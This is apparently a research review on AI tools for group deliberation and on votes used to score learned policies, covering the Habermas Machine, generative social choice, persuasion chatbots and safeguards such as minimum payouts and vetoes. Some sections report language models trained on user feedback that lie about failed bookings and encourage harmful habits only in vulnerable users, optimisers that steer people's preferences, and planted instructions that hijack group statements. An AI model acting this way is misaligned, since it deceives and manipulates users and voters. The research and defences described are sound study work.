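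The machine's statements reflected the minority's views as well as the majority's. Tessler and colleagues placed each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much weight the statements gave each side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. The statements revised after criticism gave them 0.36, which still left the majority with the larger weight of 0.64.

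People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

The final test was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to reflect the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They discussed nine questions in small groups over three weekly sessions. Agreement within groups rose again, and opinion across the whole assembly shifted in a consistent direction on five questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75% and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

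Every group in the assembly used the machine, so some of these shifts might have happened without it once people had thought about the questions. Tessler and colleagues found no clear link between which way the statements leaned and which way people moved, which is some evidence that the machine did not persuade them to move. The assembly also had no expert witnesses, who might have changed people's minds in other ways.

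### One statement or several?

A single statement may be the wrong goal when people deeply disagree. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to write a set of statements that represents the different views in a population.

Suppose 100 people will get five statements, each representing 20 of them. The guarantee applies to every group of 20 or more. If some possible statement would satisfy everyone in the group to a certain level, at least one member must be matched with a statement that satisfies them at least that much.

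The guarantee protects only one person in a group of 20, but it protects most of a larger group. If 60 people would all rate some statement as excellent, at most 19 of them can end up with something worse, because any 20 dissatisfied people would also be a group the guarantee covers.

The method finds the statement that 20 people would like best, measured by how much the least satisfied of them would like it. It assigns them that statement, sets them aside, and repeats with the remaining people.

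Suppose 20 people would all rate statement X as excellent. When the method set aside the first of them, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen X. It must therefore have chosen a statement that the 20 people it set aside in that step all rated at least as highly. The first person was one of them, so the 20 people who rated X as excellent can't all end up with something worse.

This proof assumes that the language model can predict how anyone would rate any statement and find the best of all possible statements. Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, came to meeting these assumptions with a survey of 100 Americans about abortion. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time.

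The model wrote good statements once it had a group, but it was worse at finding groups of people who could agree. The researchers therefore used a separate program to group people with similar views.

They then showed the five finished statements to 100 new people and matched each person with one. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This result is impressive on such a divisive subject, but the task is easier than the Habermas Machine's because opponents never have to endorse the same text. The five statements also describe what people think about abortion without settling what the law should be.

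A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), does not assume a perfect model. It proves a weaker guarantee for a model whose answers are only approximately right, and it limits the total length of the statements.

### Winning by being vague

In the minimum-wage example, B won because nobody ranked it last. Suppose the machine replaces B with "Workers deserve fair pay, and employers need time to plan." If each side still prefers this to the other side's proposal, the rankings stay the same and the vague statement wins, even though the group hasn't decided what to do about the minimum wage.

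*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, warns that selecting statements only by agreement may favour "anodyne" ones, because specific ones are harder to agree on. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, scores quality separately from support for this reason. It gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that could be popular but poor.

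Vagueness can be a form of vote exploitation. Some members may endorse "fair pay" because they think it means £15 an hour, while others think it means the current rate. Telling them what the statement would lead to could split them again, so the statement would fail the informed-endorsement test. If members know the statement doesn't settle the pay rate and want to record what they agree on, it hasn't misled them.

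The Habermas Machine's statements seem to have had substance. Outside judges found them more informative than the human mediators' statements, and the reward model was also trained on participants' ratings of quality. But in the follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements. They suggest starting with small groups and working upwards, so 1,000 people would begin at 100 virtual tables of ten. This would let people check each step, though the statements could still become blander at every level.

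Fish and colleagues designed their method to avoid "vague, inoffensive statements", which they argue would have resulted from giving credit for partial agreement with several statements. Instead, each statement has to express a whole viewpoint, and people rate how well it captures their own. The 2025 sequel also tells the model to take one clear stance in each statement and sets a minimum length.

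A related objection is that people may have accepted the wording without resolving anything. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the Habermas Machine's result "underdetermined" because rankings cannot show whether members reasoned their way to common ground or the machine found wording that everyone could tolerate. The changes in members' positions are better evidence. The researchers asked about those positions separately, in fixed words, so vague drafting could not have produced the extra agreement by itself.

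Some critics think that a machine should not write the agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine gives humans a secondary role. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) would instead have AI reveal agreement among statements that people wrote themselves. Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine only makes proposals, which people can criticise and reject. However, members can do this only with the statements they see, and the machine has already discarded most of its drafts by then.

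### When the predicted rankings are wrong

Those early rounds depend entirely on the reward model, which predicts each member's ranking from only a short opinion and perhaps a criticism. In the minimum-wage example, suppose it wrongly predicts that the member who ranks B first would rank A first, then B, then C. A would then win with three of the five predicted first places, although three of the five members actually like it least.

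Voting gives members some protection, because they can reject draft A if another finalist is better, but they can't vote for a good draft that wasn't among the finalists.

Tessler and colleagues warn that the model could make more of these errors for people who struggle to express their views or who don't write in standard English. They suggest showing members their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. Training on real rankings also helps. The machine's small, specialised reward model, which was trained this way, worked better than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model from 2024.

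### Exaggerated opinions and planted instructions

Members may also misstate their views on purpose. The follow-up paper acknowledges that the Habermas Machine relies on people being sincere, and recommends research into what happens when they are not.

Members could gain influence by exaggerating their opinions. The first statements weighted the two sides roughly in proportion to their numbers, much like an average, which one extreme opinion can shift. The statements revised after criticism gave minorities extra weight, so a member who was happy with a statement might pretend to object in order to pull it further their way.

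The simulated election limits what people can gain by exaggerating, because a ranking counts the same however strongly someone feels. An earlier version of the machine combined predicted strengths of preference instead, and Tessler and colleagues think it may have been easier to exploit in this way.

Exaggeration can even backfire. Suppose one of the two members who rank the minimum-wage drafts A, B, C exaggerates by writing that half measures are worse than nothing. From this statement, the reward model predicts that the member ranks them A, C, B. C now beats both A and B by 3 to 2, so the machine picks the draft this member likes least. Someone who understood the machine well could avoid this mistake, and people who used it repeatedly might learn to.

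A cruder attack is to submit instructions to the language model instead of an opinion. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this with opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. He used seven small general-purpose models rather than the Habermas Machine, replaced one opinion in each group with a planted text, and checked whether this reversed the position in the model's statement.

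A text in favour of the policy often made the group statement support it, especially when the group had no clear majority. Neutral statements became supportive 79% of the time, and even statements that had opposed the policy became supportive 58% of the time.

Gudiño-Rosero then added defences to one of the models. A filter removed suspicious entries, another step reduced each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons, and further training taught the model to count the stances before writing. Together, these defences cut the share of statements that changed from 57.9% to 20.2%.

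The filter caught more than 99% of the planted texts, but on its own it lowered the rate only to 47.7%. Many of the remaining errors probably occurred because the model had difficulty working out what the majority thought. Even without an attack, the defences changed about 15% of statements. They also train the model to follow the majority rather than to find a compromise.

Each model in this test wrote a statement, and no election was held. The Habermas Machine would have compared 16 drafts, and the members would have voted on the finalists. They could have rejected a hijacked statement if an honest one was also a finalist. This protection would be weaker in *Habermolt*, a 2026 system in which AI representatives write and rank the drafts for people.

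## Can an optimiser win votes by changing what people want or believe?

A planted instruction changes what a machine writes for voters, but a machine can also change what voters want or believe. A program scored on votes scores higher when people come to support its policy, whether because the policy improved, because they misjudged it, or because the program changed what they want.

### Biases, false beliefs and changed wants

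People often judge outcomes in ways that a program could learn and use. For example, Tacchetti and colleagues mention that people give losses more weight than gains and react to how a choice is framed.

Suppose a voter expects 10 coins a round and feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. Policy A pays 10 coins every round. Policy B pays 13 coins in half of the rounds and 8 in the rest, an average of 10.5. To the voter, B is a gain of 3 coins half the time and a loss of 2 that feels like 4 the other half, so the voter chooses A and earns half a coin less per round on average.

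Whether people see a payout as a loss depends on what they compare it with. An 8-coin payout looks generous next to 6 coins but stingy next to 10, so whoever designs the results screen can affect the vote without changing any payouts.

The timing of payments may matter too. If people mostly remember the last five of ten rounds, a policy that pays 3 coins in each early round and 8 in each late one will seem better than one that always pays 6, even though it pays 55 coins in total and the steady policy pays 60.

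An accurate explanation should remove false beliefs about a policy, like those the sports club's small print created, but it may not undo a lasting change in preferences.

### A network that learned to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that a program can find weaknesses in human choice without anyone describing them to it. They first trained a recurrent network to imitate people doing a simple task. They then froze that network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, the adversary, to push the first towards behaviour the researchers had picked. They then tested the adversary on new people.

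In one task, people chose 100 times between a left and a right square, and a smiley face appeared when they won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but it tried to make people favour one. The imitation was built from the choices of 484 earlier players. When 157 new people faced the adversary, they chose its target square 70% of the time.

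The adversary did this by controlling which rewards people found. It placed rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. People received every reward they found, so they formed their preference from real winnings, but they saw an unrepresentative sample of the rewards available.

This adversary followed each person's choices as they made them, but in another task the adversary had no information about individual players. People saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind and hold back for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of them. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared. By changing their timing, it raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the training data had been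 more likely to make mistakes.

The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. A human investor received 20 units a round and could send some to the adversary. The adversary received three times the amount sent and decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Another, trained the same way except that its goal was to equalise the two players' total earnings, left a smaller gap between them.

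Like the adversary study, Democratic AI imitates people and then optimises against the imitation, and Koster and colleagues cite that study among the work their method builds on. Votes are a much better score than clicks on an arbitrary square, because people usually vote for things they like. But a program that can learn when people will look away from a square could also learn when they will overlook a policy's faults.

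Human data made the adversary more effective. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary against a standard learning algorithm, then ran it against their imitation of people. It got the target choice 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on human data. Data that help a designer find a popular policy could therefore also help it find a manipulative one.

The tasks were simple and the rewards tiny, so people had little reason to be careful, and none of the tasks involved voting. But the imitation networks were also small, with at most ten recurrent units. The study is best read as an early proof that the method can work on people.

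### Why counting votes at the end rewards changing the voter

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when an AI system can change the person who judges it. The paper uses θ for everything in a person's mind that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Most training methods treat θ as fixed.

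Suppose a town tries a leisure policy for two years, then votes on whether to keep it or switch to the alternative. Policy A pays for a library and policy B pays for football matches. A typical voter at first values a year of the library at 6 points and a year of football at 2. After one year of football, the voter becomes a fan and values football at 9 and the library at 3.

| Standard used to rate the two years | Policy A | Policy B |
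|---|---|---|
| The voter's original wants | 12 | 4 |
| The voter's wants in each year | 12 | 11 |
| The voter's wants on polling day | 12 | 18 |

On polling day, a voter who has lived under A gives A 12 points and B 4. A voter who has lived under B gives B 18 points and A 6. Each policy would therefore win after a trial, A by 8 points and B by 12. If the chance of winning a vote follows an S-shaped curve like the one used to train HCRM, but with a gentler slope of 0.2, A wins 83% of votes and B wins 92%. A program that maximises votes will choose B, although A serves what people wanted when the trial began.

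The same incentive appears in the gradient. Let V(x, θ) be the chance of winning a vote, where x is what the policy delivers and θ is the voter's state of mind on polling day. If w is one of the policy's adjustable weights, then

dV/dw = (∂V/∂x) × (dx/dw) + (∂V/∂θ) × (dθ/dw).

The x term rewards the program for delivering more of what the voter wants, and the θ term rewards it for making the voter easier to please. Training follows the sum of the two, so it counts a vote gained either way equally. The θ term is zero only if the policy can't affect the voter or if changing the voter wouldn't affect the vote.

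Shortening the trial does not remove the incentive. After one year, B would still score 9 by the voter's new wants, while A would score 6 by the old ones. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of objective "final reward", because everything that happened is scored by the person's state of mind at the end, and they say it gives the system "carte blanche" to influence people. Adding up satisfaction year by year is somewhat safer in a short trial. A would win by 12 to 11 after two years, but B would win by 20 to 18 after three.

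B could be the right choice if the voters had never been to a match and discovered that they loved it. But the table could contain the same numbers if B had shown them conspiracy videos instead, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change was education or manipulation. In the paper's example of such a case, a person called Bob starts out not wanting to see conspiracy theories but always wants more after exposure.

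Judging everything by people's original wants would stop a system from helping them outgrow views they might later regret. It can even push people away from those wants. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would often have the system do nothing.

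### Training on clicks, approval and simulated votes

The incentive has produced this behaviour in simulations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trained programs to choose content for simulated users whose preferences could change. The table shows how well each program's choices satisfied three sets of preferences: those users had at each step, those they started with, and those they would have developed if shown random content.

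| What the program was trained for | Preferences it produced | Original preferences | Preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, adjusted for preference change | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The program trained for long-term engagement looks best if users judge it by their current preferences, and a vote would presumably reflect those. Judged by their original preferences, its choices had slightly negative value. The adjusted program gave equal weight to all three measures during training, which reduced engagement by about 30% but made its choices much better by the other two measures.

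The researchers deliberately made some preferences in their simulation easier to satisfy than others, so a program could gain by changing what users wanted. The experiment shows that a program can act on this incentive, but not how often real products create it. With real people, the two right-hand columns would also be estimates, because nobody can observe the preferences a person would otherwise have had.

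A thumbs-up is more like a vote than a click is. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to respond badly when told about it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, the model learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

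The most worrying result for elections came from simulated therapy sessions. Some users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful habits, while behaving properly with everybody else. An inspector who sampled a few dozen conversations could easily miss this behaviour. In an electorate split 49 to 51, winning over 2% of voters is enough to change the result.

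Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. In the therapy setting, adding examples of safe conduct had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying but began talking people out of their trips, for instance by casting doubt on the weather. The manipulative models often scored normally on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

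Williams and colleagues simulated all their users with language models, which they instructed to give exploitable feedback. Their results depend on some real people giving such feedback, though apparently not many need to.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come closest to training a persuader on votes. They optimised language models to compete for simulated audiences, including voters in simulated elections. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, even though they had explicitly told the models to stay truthful. Real voters might respond differently.

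### Chatbots that argue with real voters

Experiments with real people show that conversation with an AI model can change political opinions, though the models used were not trained on votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian election or the 2025 Polish election. They also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics, which is closer to a vote on a policy.

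According to Lin and colleagues, the conversations changed people's candidate preferences by more than traditional video adverts typically do, though they lasted only three to five rounds. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. If that is right, a conversation on the eve of a vote would have around three times the effect of the same conversation held more than a month earlier.

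*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes chatbots persuasive, testing 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people. Further training after a model's initial training made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made it as much as 27% more persuasive. These are relative gains, so a 51% increase would take a chatbot that moved opinion by 4 points to about 6. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. A campaign could therefore benefit without detailed files on voters or the most advanced model.

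The persuasive models worked mainly by supplying a lot of information, and much of the danger is that this information may be inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, an author of both studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." One possible explanation is that a model pushed to keep producing claims runs short of good ones. If so, a program rewarded for changing minds could spread falsehoods even when the falsehoods themselves don't help it persuade.

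Lin and colleagues also report that inaccurate claims were more common from models that supported right-wing candidates. In a commentary on the research quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that this kind of imbalance can appear even when models are explicitly told to be truthful. Two sides that both tell their models to be truthful might therefore mislead voters to different degrees.

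The AI persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to, so a warning label does not make people immune. But the effects might well be smaller in a real campaign. Participants had agreed to take part in an experiment and read what the chatbot wrote, whereas voters could close the window, hear from the other side or talk to friends.

Neither study trained a model on votes. Hackenburg and colleagues trained some of their models to be persuasive on political issues, which is similar, but those models argued for positions the researchers had chosen. A system that could write both the policy and the arguments for it would have more freedom, because if it failed to find a policy people liked, it could look for one they could easily be persuaded to support.

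### Could HCRM have won this way?

HCRM had few of these options. It could not speak to players, so it could not flatter them or make false claims. It could not build trust and then betray it, as the adversary in the trust game did, because it had no memory of a player's earlier choices. It had no round counter, although Koster and colleagues note that it could have worked out roughly how far a game had progressed if contributions changed over time. Even then, it could not have saved money for a generous finish, because it had to distribute the whole fund every round.

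The vote formula also did not reward the optimiser for changing what voters wanted, because simulated voters gave late rounds no more weight than early ones and losses no more weight than gains. The formula stayed the same throughout training, and the part of the gradient that would have rewarded such changes was zero.

Real players may still have had these biases when they voted. The order of the policies varied, so a tendency to favour the more recent game would have helped each policy about equally. The screen compared payouts with an equal split, which could have made some feel like losses, but HCRM could not have learned to exploit that from its simulated voters.

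HCMD-zero is a little more exposed to this risk. Its vote model learned from real votes, so if people gave more weight to the final rounds, the model could have learned that bias. The policy might then have gained votes from it, provided the policy could distinguish early rounds from late ones.

HCRM influenced what players learned about the game, which may have won it votes. In the equal groups, contributing everything was already the most profitable choice under the libertarian rule, but players had to discover this. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that HCRM's extra reward for high contributors helped players learn to contribute sooner, which would have left everyone with more money.

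If that is right, explaining both rules at the start could have removed HCRM's advantage. Players might then all have contributed their 10 coins, and each would have received 16 under either rule. HCRM's 64.5% of the vote in the equal groups could have fallen towards 50%, though some players might still have voted for it to protect themselves against a free rider. Even if the vote had fallen, HCRM would have won its extra votes by helping people who did not yet understand the game, not by exploiting them.

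In unequal groups, explaining HCRM could have moved votes either way, since tail players might have liked its allowance for their smaller endowments but disliked its harshness towards low contributors. HCRM's design makes exploitation unlikely, but no one has run the informed-endorsement test on it, so there is no direct evidence that its support would survive an explanation.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

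It would be strange to forbid every policy that changes what people want. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic government depends on persuasion to gain and keep authority. Ideally, people consider evidence for many views and yield to the better argument. Carroll and colleagues note that advertising, political campaigns, education and therapy all influence people. Policies do too. Someone who votes against a new cycle lane may come to like it after riding on it for a month, and few people would call that manipulation.

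The objection is good, but it doesn't make all influence acceptable. Argyle adds that the ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions, so accuracy is a natural place to draw a line. Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checking shows that researchers can measure accuracy on a large scale. A chatbot that wins votes with false claims about a tax plan crosses that line, even if campaigners have always done the same. But accuracy isn't enough, because the adversary with the two squares told no lies, and a campaign can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

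Another proposal compares how people change under the optimiser with how they would have changed without it. In their recommender study, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts" as changes that designers have reason to trust, such as those that occur when content is random. They treat changes that differ greatly from these as a warning sign of manipulation rather than proof. This makes some sense for a video feed, but a tax system has no random or neutral version. People who have lived under the current system for decades may find it fair partly because they are used to it, so using it as the baseline favours the existing system.

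A stricter standard, from the 2024 paper, is "unambiguous desirability". A policy meets it only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences that a person might come to have. In the town example, suppose that doing nothing means keeping the library. Football fails, because it scores 4 under the voter's original preferences and the library scores 12. A policy that kept the library open and added a few matches would pass if it scored 13 under the old preferences and 15 under the new ones, because the library alone scores 12 and 6.

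This standard lets a policy change people as long as neither their old selves nor their new ones would regret it. The drawback is that every possible self has a veto, so a policy fails if people rate it slightly below the status quo today, even if it would delight them once they were used to it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings only doing nothing would pass.

People can also have views about being changed. A patient who starts therapy to overcome a fear of flying wants to become someone who enjoys flying, while a person who clicks on a video has not asked for a new political outlook. The 2024 paper lists as a limitation that its mathematics cannot directly represent this difference. Asking voters beforehand which changes they would welcome might help, but a program searching through thousands of policies may find one that changes people in a way nobody thought to ask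 about.

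## What should a vote on learned policies require?

Nobody can list every way in which a program might win votes unfairly, so a vote on learned policies needs safeguards that work without such a list. These can be built into the score that the program maximises, the policy itself, the ballot, or the institution that holds the vote. Each safeguard has drawbacks, and some interfere with others.

### Protecting the worst-off

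If a program is scored only on votes, neglecting the people on the losing side does not lower its score. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They suggest changing the score to prevent this, much as many countries protect minorities in law.

One possible change is a penalty for letting anybody fall below a minimum. Suppose four players share 24 coins, the rival policy is an equal split, and the minimum is 4 coins. Each player votes for whichever policy pays them more, and a player who gets the same from both counts as half a vote. The score is

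votes − λ × (4 − lowest payout),

where the part in brackets is zero if everyone gets at least 4 coins. The weight λ is the number of votes the program will give up to reduce the worst-off player's shortfall by one coin.

| Division | Votes | Shortfall | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.25 | Score at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8, 8, 0) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| (7, 7, 7, 3) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
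| (7, 7, 6, 4) | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With no penalty, the first two divisions score the same, although one leaves a player with nothing. Any positive penalty weight λ makes the second division score higher than the first. The preferred policy changes again at λ = 0.5, where 3 − λ equals 2.5. Above that weight, the preferred policy keeps everyone at the minimum but gets half a vote less.

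A minimum limits how much a majority can take, but the majority can still take something. If the players could split coins, (6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 4.5) would win three votes with no penalty.

An average score can also hide rare but severe shortfalls. If a policy leaves somebody with nothing in one game out of 100 and meets the minimum in the rest, the average shortfall is only 0.04 coins. At λ = 0.5, that lowers the program's score by only 0.02 votes. Building a hard minimum into the payout formula avoids this problem. Testers can check the minimum by looking at the lowest payouts, rather than the average, in games with new people.

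The main drawback of a guaranteed minimum is that it can protect free riders. HCRM discourages free riding by returning almost nothing to low contributors, and guaranteeing everyone an equal share of the fund would undo that. Guaranteeing that players get back at least what they gave would weaken the deterrent less. In the earlier example, three players contribute all 10 of their coins and a fourth contributes 2. With this guarantee, the fourth would finish with 10 coins instead of 8, and each of the others would get 16.4 instead of about 17.1, so players would still earn much more by contributing everything.

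Designers also have to decide who counts as worst off. Suppose the head player starts a round with 10 coins and ends with 7, while each tail player goes from 4 to 6. The tail players have the fewest coins, but only the head player has lost any. Koster and colleagues consider the danger to minorities less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one. A minimum number of coins would protect the tail players, who already have most of the votes, while a limit on losses would protect the head player.

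### Giving minorities a veto

A minimum payout works only for harms that designers can measure. For other harms, voters could report their objections. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) propose that people rate the options and mark the ones they find acceptable. A policy then needs enough voters to accept it, and it fails if some voters object to it while everyone accepts another option. Minorities also get a proportional veto, like the one Chooi and colleagues propose for group statements.

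Here, voters cannot join in blocking a policy they have marked as acceptable. Dong and colleagues show that without this condition, vetoes can leave only an option that nobody accepts, even when almost everyone accepts almost all the others. The policies that survive the vetoes could then go to an ordinary majority vote.

If vetoes depend on the list of options, a program can weaken them by making the list longer. Suppose it produces 100 policies, and 80 are variations on one idea that harms a minority of 30%. To block a policy, the minority must prefer more than 70 of the others to it, so it can block at most 29, which leaves at least 51 of the harmful ones. Organisers could limit how many policies each side may add. They could also measure vetoes against every possible policy, such as every way of dividing a sum of money. Dong and colleagues' definitions allow this.

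A learned policy may make thousands of decisions, and a minority could lose nearly all of them. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) considers rules that rank options repeatedly, and warns that averaging people's preferred rules can produce rankings that almost never match the minority's. The paper's goal is a rule that agrees with a group making up 30% of voters on at least 30% of the pairs it ranks. Testers could check this by running a policy on past cases, but a policy that passes might still side with the minority only on the decisions that matter least.

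### Policies that voters can predict

Voters can judge a policy from an explanation only if someone can explain it. Because HCRM has no memory, Koster and colleagues could draw it as a coloured surface. One axis shows what fraction of their endowment the head player gave, the other shows the same for the tail players, and the colour shows how the policy splits the fund between them. The drawing simplifies the policy a little, because a single axis for three tail players can't show what happens when one gives less than the others.

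The lack of memory also protects privacy. HCRM can't keep a record of who gave little in earlier rounds, and it ignores which seat a player occupies. An inspector can check these limits from the network's design without understanding its weights. However, these limits apply only to the policy, and an institution that runs it could still keep everyone's records for other purposes.

Some policies need records of the past to work well. The simulated workers in the AI Economist reduced their taxes by moving income from one year to another. Taxing each worker's two-year average income would close that loophole, but it would require a record of the previous year's income.

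In the common-pool study, Koster and colleagues' learned policy used its memory to exclude players who had returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then tempt them back with a generous offer. Their simple rule uses only each player's last return and the size of the pool. Yet when they first tested both on people, total earnings did not reliably differ, and the simple rule divided the money more equally. Designers could therefore let a program search with few restrictions, then put a simpler copy of its policy on the ballot. The copy would need its own tests, since it might lose whatever made the original popular.

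Programs can also search for policies written as readable code. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) uses a language model to propose changes to hospital policies in this form, then scores the policies in simulations under constraints that include safety and access to care.

But people can read code without knowing what it will do. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examines rules that language models developed for fitting items into as few bins as possible. One rule's behaviour had a threshold of 21 that was not apparent anywhere in its code. The study favours a stricter standard, under which users must be able to predict a method's results correctly and efficiently.

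Organisers of a vote could apply this standard by describing ten new situations and asking voters what each player would receive. If most voters get the answers wrong, the organisers need a better explanation or a simpler policy. Koster and colleagues asked players to rate how predictable HCRM was, which is weaker evidence than testing whether they could predict what it would do.

### Rivals, voters and repeat votes

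The choice of options can decide a vote, so a policy's designers shouldn't choose all of them. The ballot could include the existing policy and one nominated by critics. Rivals that the program did not train against are especially useful. HCRM, for example, did not train against the libertarian rule or the human referees.

Testing a policy against each extra rival takes many more votes. HCRM won 54.5% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule. If that were a policy's true support, researchers would need nearly 1,000 independent votes to have an 80% chance of detecting its lead at the usual 5% significance level. Ten such contests would take nearly 10,000 votes, and more if members of the same group tend to vote alike.

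Using voters from outside the training sample makes the policy harder to game and shows whether it works for people other than those it was trained on. Recruiting new voters from the same websites tests this only partly. A stricter test would leave a whole region or age group out of the training data and then hold the vote among its members. An and Du list a similar problem, keeping a learned voting rule's good properties when the electorate changes, as unsolved. However, leaving a group out of the training data may make the policy serve that group less well, because the program has no data on how its members behave.

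People should also vote both after trying a policy and after hearing an explanation of it, because each can reveal things that the other misses. A policy that takes all of a player's coins in one round out of 200 will seem harmless to about 95% of people who try it for ten rounds. An explanation can reveal this rule, but may not show how other players will react to the policy.

A comparison group would help separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of having more time to think. Suppose support for a policy falls from 60% to 52% after an explanation, but only from 60% to 57% in groups that play a few more rounds instead. The explanation then accounts for about 5 of the 8 points. A vote like this takes longer and costs more.

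A single vote may also come too early. In another common-pool experiment, Koster and colleagues had groups play three games in a row. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the learned policy, but fell under a rule that gave players shares in proportion to what they had last returned. A policy could therefore be set to expire after a few years unless voters renewed it. Shorter terms would make mistakes easier to correct, but they would also make planning harder and give people more chances to influence the next policy.

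### Paying voters for good predictions

A good explanation helps only if voters consider it, and in a large vote they have little reason to. If the right result would gain a voter £200 and their vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding it, working out how to vote is worth at most 20p to them on average.

Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, propose a solution called majority rule with betting. The organisers draw a committee at random from the population. Its members predict how the other members will vote, then choose between two options. The majority's choice usually wins, but there is a small chance that one randomly chosen member's vote decides the result instead. The organisers pay members for accurate predictions, using a formula that maximises their expected payment if they report what they believe.

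Paying people to learn about others also helps them learn what is good for themselves, because a policy's effect on one person is often a clue to its effect on everyone else.

Suppose a new tax would benefit either 80% of people or 20%, with equal probability. In a simplified version of the method, each member states the probability q that a majority of the others will support the tax. Each member then receives £100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if a majority does and £100 × (1 − q²) if it doesn't. A member who knows nothing about the tax says 50% and gets £75 either way.

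Another member studies the tax and finds that they would benefit. This finding is four times as likely if the tax benefits 80% of people as if it benefits 20%, so they should raise q to 80%. If the other members are also well informed, the expected payment is 0.8 × £96 + 0.2 × £36 = £84. If the member had instead found that they would lose, they would lower q to 20% and expect the same payment. Studying the tax therefore earns them an extra £9 on average.

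The payments also encourage members to vote honestly. In an ordinary vote, a poorly informed member might reason that their vote matters only if the others are tied, and that a tie would be evidence about the tax. This could lead them to vote against the option that seems better to them. With betting, a member who sees a link between the result and their own interests can improve their prediction by studying those interests. Once they know which option is better for them, they would learn nothing more from a tie, so they can vote for that option.

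The method doesn't let anybody buy votes, and good forecasters get no extra influence. Members predict only how the others will vote, so they can't earn more by voting to match their own prediction.

It has serious limits, which Camara and colleagues mostly acknowledge. This simple version assumes that everyone has equally strong preferences and learns either everything about their own interests or nothing. Because the organisers don't know how hard it is to learn about the options, the proof allows the payments to grow without limit. Members may also all end up not studying, since there's little point in studying to predict uninformed votes. Even then, in a large committee, the result should be no worse on average than choosing whichever option looked best at the start. Camara and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

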